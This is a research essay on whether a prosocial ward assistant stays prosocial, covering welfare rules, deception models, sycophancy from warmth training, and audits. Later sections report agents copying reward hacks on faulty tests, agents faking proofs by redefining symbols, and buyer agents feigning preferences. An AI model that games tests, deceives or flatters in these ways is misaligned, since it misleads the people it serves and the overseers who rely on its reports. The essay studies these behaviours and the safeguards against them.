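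and points out that choosing any such formula requires a value judgement. With the second rule, R would still warn Ana first if the delay cost a hundred people 4 each. With the first, it would let one person bear almost any loss if enough others gained a little.

*What is the general Welfare?* (2025) traces the disagreement to John Harsanyi and John Rawls, who both asked what people would choose if they did not know their position in society. Harsanyi concluded that rational people would maximise the sum, and Rawls that they would protect the worst off. Rawls applied this argument only to what he called primary goods, such as rights and income, so it may not cover a wasted walk to a drawer. His rule also ignores how welfare is distributed above the minimum. If Ana loses 6.6 whatever R does, the rule gives R no reason to spare Ben and Carla any loss. A common remedy is to compare the next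 worst-off person whenever the worst-off fare equally under the options.

Other rules fall between these two. Suppose the staff have to agree each week on where to keep the key. Ana and Ben want drawer 1, Carla wants drawer 2, and each gains 1 in a week when the key is in the drawer they want. *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) uses the same pattern of preferences to show that maximising the sum always favours the majority. Its proposed rule gives each person control of an equal share of the decision. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) lists another rule, Nash welfare, which maximises the product of everyone's utilities.

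| Rule | Weeks in drawer 1 | Average for Ana and Ben | Average for Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | all | 1 | 0 |
| Best for the worst off | half | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Nash welfare | two thirds | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Equal shares in the decision | two thirds | 0.67 | 0.33 |

For small recurring conflicts like this one, the last two seem most reasonable, because under them Carla sometimes gets her way and the majority still counts for more.

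R also needs a way to compare people. According to *Welfarist Control Design* (2026), the rules available to a designer depend on which comparisons are possible, such as who is worse off or who gains more from a change. R's figures for the list assume that a loss of 4 means the same for Ben as for Ana. If Ben and Carla really lose 3 each from the delay, the total falls to 6 and both rules favour Ana. Someone who complains loudly about small things could shift the decision just as easily.

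### Help that nobody wanted

The weight R gives to Ana's welfare multiplies whatever R believes about her, including its mistakes. Suppose R believes that a warning will spare her a loss of 6.6 and disturb her by 2, for a net benefit of 4.6. In fact, Ana is glad to have a minute alone and doesn't mind opening the wrong drawer, so the warning would spare her no loss and disturb her by 8. R would not warn her if it gave her welfare no weight, but with a large weight it would interrupt its own work to warn her and leave her worse off.

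Mistakes of this kind are likely when a program uses itself as the model for others. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025), agents learn to read a partner's internal state from its emotional display by consulting the function that generates their own displays. This works if the two are built alike. R may handle hundreds of messages an hour without strain. If it assumes that Ana is the same, it sets her loss from an interruption at 0 and warns her even when it is 99% sure that she saw the move. Her expected loss from silence is then only 1.1, less than her actual loss of 2 from the interruption. The agents built by Albarracin and colleagues avoid part of this problem. They assume that a partner has the same structure as they do, but infer from its behaviour how cooperative, consistent and concerned it is.

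The simplest reply is to ask. Suppose R thinks there is a 70% chance that Ana wants help, worth 4.6 to her, and a 30% chance that she wants to be left alone and would lose 8. A short question costs her 1 either way. The expected benefits are

$$\text{warn: }0.7\times4.6-0.3\times8=0.82,\qquad \text{ask first: }0.7\times4.6-1=2.22.$$

With these numbers, R should ask whenever the chance that she wants help is between about 22% and 87.5%. It should stay silent below that range and tell her above it. A program that asks everyone about everything would annoy people, so it should remember the answers.

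R can also help without knowing what Ana wants, by making sure she can still do many different things. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2021) trains an agent to maximise the number or variety of states another agent can reach. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (2024) adds a bonus to an agent's reward for leaving others able to start activities they might want to pursue. The weight on the bonus sets how much of its own reward the agent will give up to keep an activity possible. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) combines a penalty for side effects with an incentive for empathy. Its agent learns how valuable states would be under many randomly generated goals.

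On the ward, R could put a note on drawer 1 saying where the key is. Ana can read it or ignore it, and nobody has to talk to her. Keeping options open is a good default while R knows little, but it is a crude measure of what people want. Being able to open ten empty drawers doesn't help someone who needs one key. People's options also conflict, because a visitor can also reach a key that is within Ana's easy reach.

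### People who take advantage

An agent with unconditional concern for others does worse when its partner has none. When Albarracin and colleagues paired an agent with $\lambda=0.6$ with a selfish one, it kept cooperating while its partner defected, and it earned 4.99 fewer points per round than its partner. It could learn to predict the defections, but it kept cooperating because its weight was fixed. Hughes and colleagues similarly acknowledge that their guilt-prone agents are "quite exploitable", since a group cooperates only if nearly all its members have the trait.

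Conditional concern protects an agent better. Kong and colleagues placed one agent among three selfish learners in the game Cleanup. An agent trained to maximise the group's reward did all the cleaning and earned nothing. A LASE agent used gifts to get one of the learners to clean, and collected apples itself. The group's total reward was similar in both cases.

A designer could combine the two approaches by giving everyone a minimum weight and adding more for people who reciprocate. With a minimum of 0.31, R would warn anyone about the key. But R would also cooperate with someone who is certain to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where R loses 1 point to give the other player 4 and the threshold for $w$ is 0.25. The designer cannot separate kindness from being exploited using the weight alone, because in both cases R accepts a small loss for someone else's larger gain.

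When someone exploits a ward assistant's concern, the effect on other people matters more than the effect on the assistant. If Ben discovers that R stops its other work to help anyone who looks worried, he may start looking worried whenever he wants a list printed. R loses little, but Ana and Carla have to wait. R can deal with much of this by counting their delays against each favour, without judging whether Ben deserves help. It also has to correct its model of Ben. If he looks just as worried when nothing is wrong, his expression is no longer evidence that he needs anything, and R should go by what it knows about his situation instead.

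## Whether a prosocial agent stays prosocial

When Ben pretends to be worried, R helps the wrong person, but its priorities stay the same. R could stop being prosocial even if no one deceives it. It could keep an accurate model of Ana but start using it against her, or it could keep sounding helpful without helping.

One view is that understanding others helps a prosocial agent stay prosocial. An agent that knows what its partners want and expect can coordinate with them, notice who returns favours and avoid harming anyone by accident. The other view is that theory of mind helps an agent pursue whatever goal it already has.

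### One belief, two uses

Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, break one agent's influence on another into steps. For R and Ana, the formula is

$$\frac{\partial P(a_{Ana})}{\partial \pi_R}=\frac{\partial P(a_{Ana})}{\partial \pi_{Ana}}\cdot\frac{\partial \pi_{Ana}}{\partial b_{Ana}}\cdot\frac{\partial b_{Ana}}{\partial \pi_R}.$$

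Read from the right, the formula shows that a change in R's behaviour $\pi_R$ changes Ana's belief $b_{Ana}$, which changes how she chooses and therefore what she does. R's goal isn't in the formula and matters only when R decides which of Ana's possible actions to bring about. If the two want the same thing, R has no reason to hide or falsify anything, so it influences her by telling her what it knows, but if their goals conflict, R may do better when her belief is wrong.

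A helpful R can use the entry "Ana believes the key is in drawer 1" to correct her, while an R that wants her out of the way can use the same entry to decide to leave her searching there. The second view is therefore right about the ability itself, and the first is right about agents whose interests largely coincide or who meet often enough to benefit from reciprocity.

Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, give a definition of deception that refers only to behaviour. Agent $S$ deceives agent $T$ about a statement if

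- $S$ intends to bring about $T$'s decision,
- $T$ believes the statement, and it is false, and
- $S$ does not believe it.

An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it knew the statement was true, and would have acted differently if it had known the statement was false. It intends an effect if it acted to bring that effect about, so it would have done something else if the effect had been certain to happen regardless. An umpire who misjudges a ball does not deceive the players, because the umpire believes the call.

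In their main example, an army has a 90% chance of being strong and a 10% chance of being weak, and its opponent wants to attack only a weak army. The army earns 2 points if it isn't attacked, and 1 point for defending if it is strong or retreating if it is weak. If the opponent attacks any army that retreats, a weak army earns 1 point by retreating and 2 by defending. The payoffs alone are therefore enough to make a weak army defend and deceive its opponent into thinking it is strong.

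### A deceiver written in Jason

The Jason model by Sarkadi and colleagues shows each step of a planned deception. Suppose Ben doesn't want R to warn Ana, because she would find out that he moved the key. R asks him whether he has told her about the move. He has not, but R will assume that she knows if it believes he has. If Ben were the deceiver in the model, he would reason as follows:

1. He adds each possible answer to his model of R and works out what R would conclude. "Yes" leads R to the conclusion he wants, and "no" does not.
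2. He estimates the chance that a lie will work as $\alpha\beta\gamma$, where $\alpha$ is R's trust in him, $\beta$ his skill at reading that trust, and $\gamma$ his confidence in his model of R.
3. He lies if the estimate reaches his threshold, which is 0.25 for a "reckless" deceiver and 0.75 for a "cautious" one. Otherwise he tells the truth.

R has a threshold too. It believes Ben if its trust in him is at least 0.25 when R is "credulous", or 0.75 when R is "sceptical". Below the threshold, it believes the opposite of what he says. In the example that Sarkadi and colleagues work through, $\alpha=0.4$ and $\beta=\gamma=0.8$, so the estimate is about 0.26. The four combinations then turn out like this:

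| | Credulous R | Sceptical R |
|---|---|---|
| Reckless Ben lies | R believes the lie | R rejects the lie and is right |
| Cautious Ben tells the truth | R believes the truth | R rejects the truth and is wrong |

In the last case, Ben admits that he has not told Ana, but R concludes that he has, so Ana gets no warning. Sarkadi and colleagues call this "unintended deception" and argue that sceptics can form false beliefs without anyone trying to deceive them.

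The result depends on the rule that R believes the opposite of what a distrusted source says. If R thought that Ben's answers were right 40% of the time and had no other evidence, his "no" would leave it 60% sure that he had told Ana. In the earlier calculation, silence was the better choice only if R was more than 87.5% sure, so R would still warn her. Distrust should usually make R less certain, and R should believe the opposite only if the source is nearly always wrong.

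The cautious deceiver is more relevant to whether a stance lasts. It tells the truth only because it expects a lie to fail, so its record looks the same as an honest agent's until others trust it enough that it expects a lie to work. Sarkadi and colleagues worked out every combination of profiles and parameter ranges but did not test the model on people. They also leave open how a program should estimate the three parameters.

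### Deception that nobody asked for

Sarkadi and colleagues gave their deceiver the desire to mislead, but the agents in *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) have only a reward to maximise and a recursive theory of mind. A seller watches a buyer's actions to learn what the buyer likes. Buyers that model the seller's reasoning show interest in an item they don't want, so that the seller offers the one they want at a lower price. Sellers that expect this reinterpret the buyer's signals or ignore them.

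The researchers measured the distortion by mutual information, which is how much an action reduces uncertainty about a preference:

$$I=H(\text{preference})-H(\text{preference}\mid\text{action}),$$

where $H$ is uncertainty in bits. Suppose a buyer is equally likely to prefer apples or oranges. If the buyer always reaches for the preferred fruit, the seller learns one full bit. If the buyer reaches for the other fruit a quarter of the time, the seller learns only 0.19 bits, so even occasional feints hide most of the information. Savvy buyers in the simulation reduced the mutual information in this way.

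The simulation is good evidence for the second view, since the deception came from theory of mind and self-interest without any instruction to deceive. But the buyer and seller have opposing interests in the price, so the simulation gives no reason to expect deception from an R that gives real weight to Ana's welfare, unless R also stands to gain from her mistake.

*An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind* (2023) simulated the evolution of deception in societies of deceivers and investigators with different orders of theory of mind. Higher orders affected the two groups differently, and investigators needed to be one order above the deceivers to dominate them. When either side moves to a higher order, the other therefore has a reason to do the same. Population size and learning from others also influenced which strategies dominated.

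If this holds outside the simulation, R can't rely on deeper reasoning alone to protect it from deception. It would have to keep reasoning one level deeper than the best deceiver it meets, and would then reason too deeply about most of the staff, who aren't trying to deceive it.

### Noticing that something is wrong

An agent can also notice deception that it cannot explain. Alon and colleagues (2024) tested this in a 12-round game. In each round, a sender gets one unit of money and offers the receiver a share. If the receiver refuses, neither gets anything. The receiver considers three kinds of sender. One makes random offers, and the other two start low and offer more when the receiver refuses, up to different limits. Refusing a random offer doesn't improve the next one, so a receiver that thinks the offers are random accepts them all.

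A sender that models the receiver's beliefs can exploit this. It starts with a generous offer, which the two bargaining types would hardly ever make, so the receiver concludes that the offers are random. The sender then cuts its offers sharply, and the receiver keeps accepting. A random sender makes each of the 11 possible offers with a probability of 1/11, so a run of low offers is as likely as any other particular run. In the simulations, the sender kept 40 to 70% more than the receiver expected.

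The receiver has no model of a sender that reasons about it, so Bayes' rule can never lead it to the truth. Alon and colleagues add two checks that don't require such a model:

- *Typical behaviour.* Each particular run of random offers is equally likely, but few of them repeat one low offer again and again. The receiver simulates many runs for each type of sender and compresses them with gzip, a common file-compression program. If the real run compresses much better or worse than the simulated ones, the receiver rules that type out.
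- *Expected reward.* The receiver rules a type out if its own total earnings fall outside the range it would expect with that type.

Once the receiver has ruled out every type, it refuses all further offers. This costs both sides money, but the sender can foresee it, so the threat deters it. Senders still pretended to be random, but they had to vary their offers and leave the receiver a more typical total, which narrowed the gap in earnings. One of the two deceptive senders stopped dealing with the receiver unless the checks were lenient.

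Strict checks also raised false alarms. They flagged senders whose offers really were random, and the receiver then lost money by refusing them. On the ward, false alarms would fall on people who need help. Suppose 5% of the staff try to deceive R, and a check flags 90% of them along with 10% of everyone else. The probability that a flagged person is a deceiver is

$$\frac{0.05\times0.9}{0.05\times0.9+0.95\times0.1}\approx0.32,$$

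so about two thirds of those flagged are innocent. The innocent ones may well include Ana on a bad day, since a worried person behaves less typically than usual. R should respond to a flag by checking what the person says before acting on it, while continuing to help. A permanent refusal is a sensible deterrent in a bargaining game but a bad policy for a ward assistant.

R should also check the context of a claim, which is more useful than cues such as brief facial expressions. *Deception Analysis with Artificial Intelligence* (Sarkadi, 2024) reports fairly strong agreement among researchers that judging people by such cues detects deception only slightly better than chance. If Ben says that he told Ana about the key at noon, R can check whether she was on the ward then.

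### The wish to please

A kind partner can also weaken R's prosocial stance if R learns to seek approval instead of giving help. Suppose Ana comes in close to tears and says, "The key's in drawer 1, isn't it?" Agreeing would please her for a moment, but then she would search the wrong drawer.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested whether language models trained to sound kind make this kind of mistake. They first reported the results in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), which *Nature* published in April 2026 as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style without changing the content. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies, including GPT-4o, the largest, and asked them questions about general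 knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average, an increase of about 60% relative to the original models. The effect depended on what else the user's message contained:

| The user's message | Extra errors after warmth training, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Question only | 7.4 |
| Question and admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
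| Question and sadness | 11.9 |
| Question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| Question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The warm models lost the most accuracy with sad users (third row), which is worrying for R because these users may need accurate help the most. The last two rows show sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Overall, warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm a false belief.

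Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model on one test, and refused harmful requests about as often. Shorter replies accounted for little of the difference. In the most convincing control, the researchers trained three models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Instructing a model to be warm, instead of training it, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

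This is strong evidence that warmth training of this kind reduces accuracy in these five models. But all five date from 2024, and Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that companies may use more sophisticated training. They also measured how warm the replies sounded, not how much weight the models gave to anyone's welfare. So the study shows that training a program to sound caring can make it less helpful, but not that caring about users makes a program less truthful. A designer who wants R to help Ana should therefore score it on whether she finds the key as well as on whether she liked the answer.

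The researchers suggest that warm writing and agreement often go together in the human text that models learn from, or that human raters reward warmth over correctness. They propose training for warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of kind disagreement, such as skilled therapists' replies. They tested neither remedy.

### The example of peers

R may also learn from other assistants. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents to see whether they copy one another's cheating. Each agent had to write a program and could run it on a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade using tricks to pass that test and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task properly.

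When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of what their teammates had submitted. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. When Vaid planted the record instead of letting a team produce it, a single accepted cheat raised cheating from 44% to 96% in the model used for most of the experiments, and from 17% to 58% in another. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

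Peers were not the only influence on cheating. Telling lone agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted led 30 of 68 (44%) to cheat without an example, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence. Similarly, if a hospital marks a task "complete" as soon as R prints a list, R may learn to skip the warnings that delay printing, even if no other assistant does.

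Vaid discusses two explanations for the copying. An accepted cheat may act as permission, or it may simply show agents a method that works. Agents copied the same cheat far more often when it was marked "accepted" than otherwise, which supports the first explanation. But most agents also copied a cheat marked "rejected", which supports the second. If agents were responding to permission, the effect could carry over to neglecting people. If they mainly needed to learn a method, it might not, because R doesn't need a special technique to stay silent.

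These experiments are strong evidence that agents copy cheating on programming tasks but only weak evidence about concern for others. Passing a faulty test hurt nobody, so no agent had to choose between a reward and someone's welfare. The effect also faded when the context changed. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second.

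Cheating learned in training may have wider effects, because training changes the model itself. Golechha, Black and Bloom's *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes an earlier Anthropic finding that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks during training also misbehaved in unrelated situations. Vaid's agents had only read about cheating, and their underlying models stayed the same.

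Cheating has also spread outside controlled experiments. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that shared a library of mathematical proofs. One agent discovered that it could make an unproven statement trivially true by redefining the symbols in the theorem. The platform added every accepted proof to the library, where agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent proofs. In another incident, agents shared exploits on a message board. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* warns against reading too much into this incident, because the agents had probably found the board only while already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid avoided this problem by planting the record at random.

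Experimenters could test this directly by giving several ward assistants a shared log in which one of them skips warnings and still gets credit for its work. They could then count how many of the others stop warning people, and check whether those assistants start again once they can no longer see the log.

### Honesty rules

A designer could forbid R to deceive anyone, whatever it would gain, but such a rule is hard to word. A ban on false statements is too weak because, as Sarkadi and colleagues point out, a deceiver can sometimes reach its goal by telling the truth. Asked about the key, R could reply, "I saw it in drawer 1 this morning," even if it knew the key had since been moved. A ban on causing false beliefs would stop R from even tidying a drawer while Ana was out, since she might then be wrong about where things were.

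The definition by Ward and colleagues suggests a better rule: R must never choose an action because of the false belief it will produce. This rule would allow tidying but forbid the misleading answer. R would also need a duty to correct false beliefs it causes as a side effect. The 2023 paper by Ward and colleagues only defines deception and leaves prevention to later work.

Vaid's results show that a rule stated only in a prompt may not hold. Every agent's instructions forbade cheating, but most agents cheated anyway when they could see a cheat that had been accepted. A designer can enforce a rule more reliably in a Jason program by writing it into the conditions of every plan that sends a message. In the deceiver by Sarkadi and colleagues, the plan for answering a question does not require the agent to believe its answer. Adding that condition would prevent outright lies but not misleading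 truths.

### Trust for each partner

R can keep a separate estimate of how far it trusts each person and update it after every claim it is able to check. Several of the programs described earlier do something like this, and it protected them in simulations. The cautious deceiver can exploit this method, because his true claims raise R's trust until he thinks a lie is likely enough to work. Suppose R calculates trust as the number of true claims plus one, divided by the total number of claims plus two. After 20 claims, 18 of them true, its trust in Ben is $19/22\approx0.86$. If $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 0.95, Ben's estimate that a lie will work has reached 0.78, and he starts lying.

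R could protect itself by judging Ben's honesty only on claims he would have gained from falsifying. Twenty true reports about the weather are weak evidence that he will be honest when the truth would embarrass him. This would extend PsychSim's check on motives, but it would need testing, partly because R must know what Ben wants before it can tell which claims to count.

Sharing these estimates between assistants saves time, but liars can then try to corrupt the shared estimates too. In *Deception Undermines the Stability of Cooperation in Games of Indirect Reciprocity*, Számadó, Szalai and Scheuring (2016) simulated groups whose members help those with a good reputation. Once some members could spread false gossip, the group no longer agreed on who was good, and cooperation collapsed. An assistant should therefore give its own experience more weight than reports from others, and record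 where each report came from.

### Institutions that reward cooperation

Rules and incentives outside R can reduce the disadvantage of caring about others. *The evolution of deception* (Sarkadi, Rutherford and colleagues, 2021) studies deception in public goods games, in which members of a group pay into a common fund that benefits everyone, including those who pay nothing. Each member is tempted to let the others pay, and a deceptive member can also pretend to have paid. An institution that rewards contributors therefore has to verify contributions, or it will also reward members who successfully pretend to have paid.

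A few deceivers may do lasting damage. In simulations from *Information-theoretic models of deception* (Kopp, Korb and Mills, 2018), a very small group of deceivers that entered a much larger honest population for a limited time could shift it strongly towards agents that never cooperate.

Vaid's experiments provide the most direct tests of institutional safeguards for AI agents, although they concern cheating and not neglect of people:

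| Safeguard | Agents that cheated without it | Agents that cheated with it |
|---|---|---|
| A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
| One warning from an honest teammate, cheat not marked | 76% | 15% |
| Two warnings, cheat not marked | 76% | 3% |
| Honest agents post warnings in networks of 256 | 30% | 12% |

Warnings worked much less well when the record had already marked a cheat "accepted". After the warning, 82% of agents still cheated, compared with 20% when the cheat had no mark. Even though an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record cheated too. Vaid therefore recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and ensuring that warnings reach the team first. It is not yet known whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would help.

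This suggests that the hospital should not mark R's work "complete" until someone has checked how R treated people while doing it. The hospital should also give other assistants a way to object before it marks the work complete.

### Audits of attributed beliefs

An auditor can look for cases in which R believed that Ana was wrong, expected to gain from her mistake, and did not correct it. In a Jason program, the auditor can also read the beliefs R attributes to Ana and see their sources, which helps distinguish failures that look the same from outside. If R recorded that Ana knew about the move, it stayed silent because it was wrong about what she knew, but if it recorded that she did not know, its silence needs another explanation.

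R may have been busy, and Ward and colleagues' definition of intention suggests how to find out. The auditor reruns the case in a simulation where Ana goes to drawer 1 whatever R says. If R was silent because it was busy, it will still be silent. If it now tells her where the key is, it had been silent to send her to the wrong drawer. Ward and colleagues caution that behaviour may not always reveal an agent's beliefs and intentions, so the auditor should try several variations of the case.

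Audits are harder when a language model makes the decisions, because the beliefs it writes down may not be the ones that drive its actions. In a small test, Vaid trained a probe on the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-8B, to detect a statement that cheating was permitted. On a scale from 0 for working alone to 1 for explicit permission, agents that saw a cheat marked as accepted scored 0.49, and those that saw the same cheat without that mark scored 0.35. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the method is promising but not yet dependable enough for audits.

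Nobody seems to have tested whether regular audits keep an agent prosocial over months of use. A trial would have to sample times when R said nothing as well as the messages it sent, because R can exploit Ana's false belief without sending a message.
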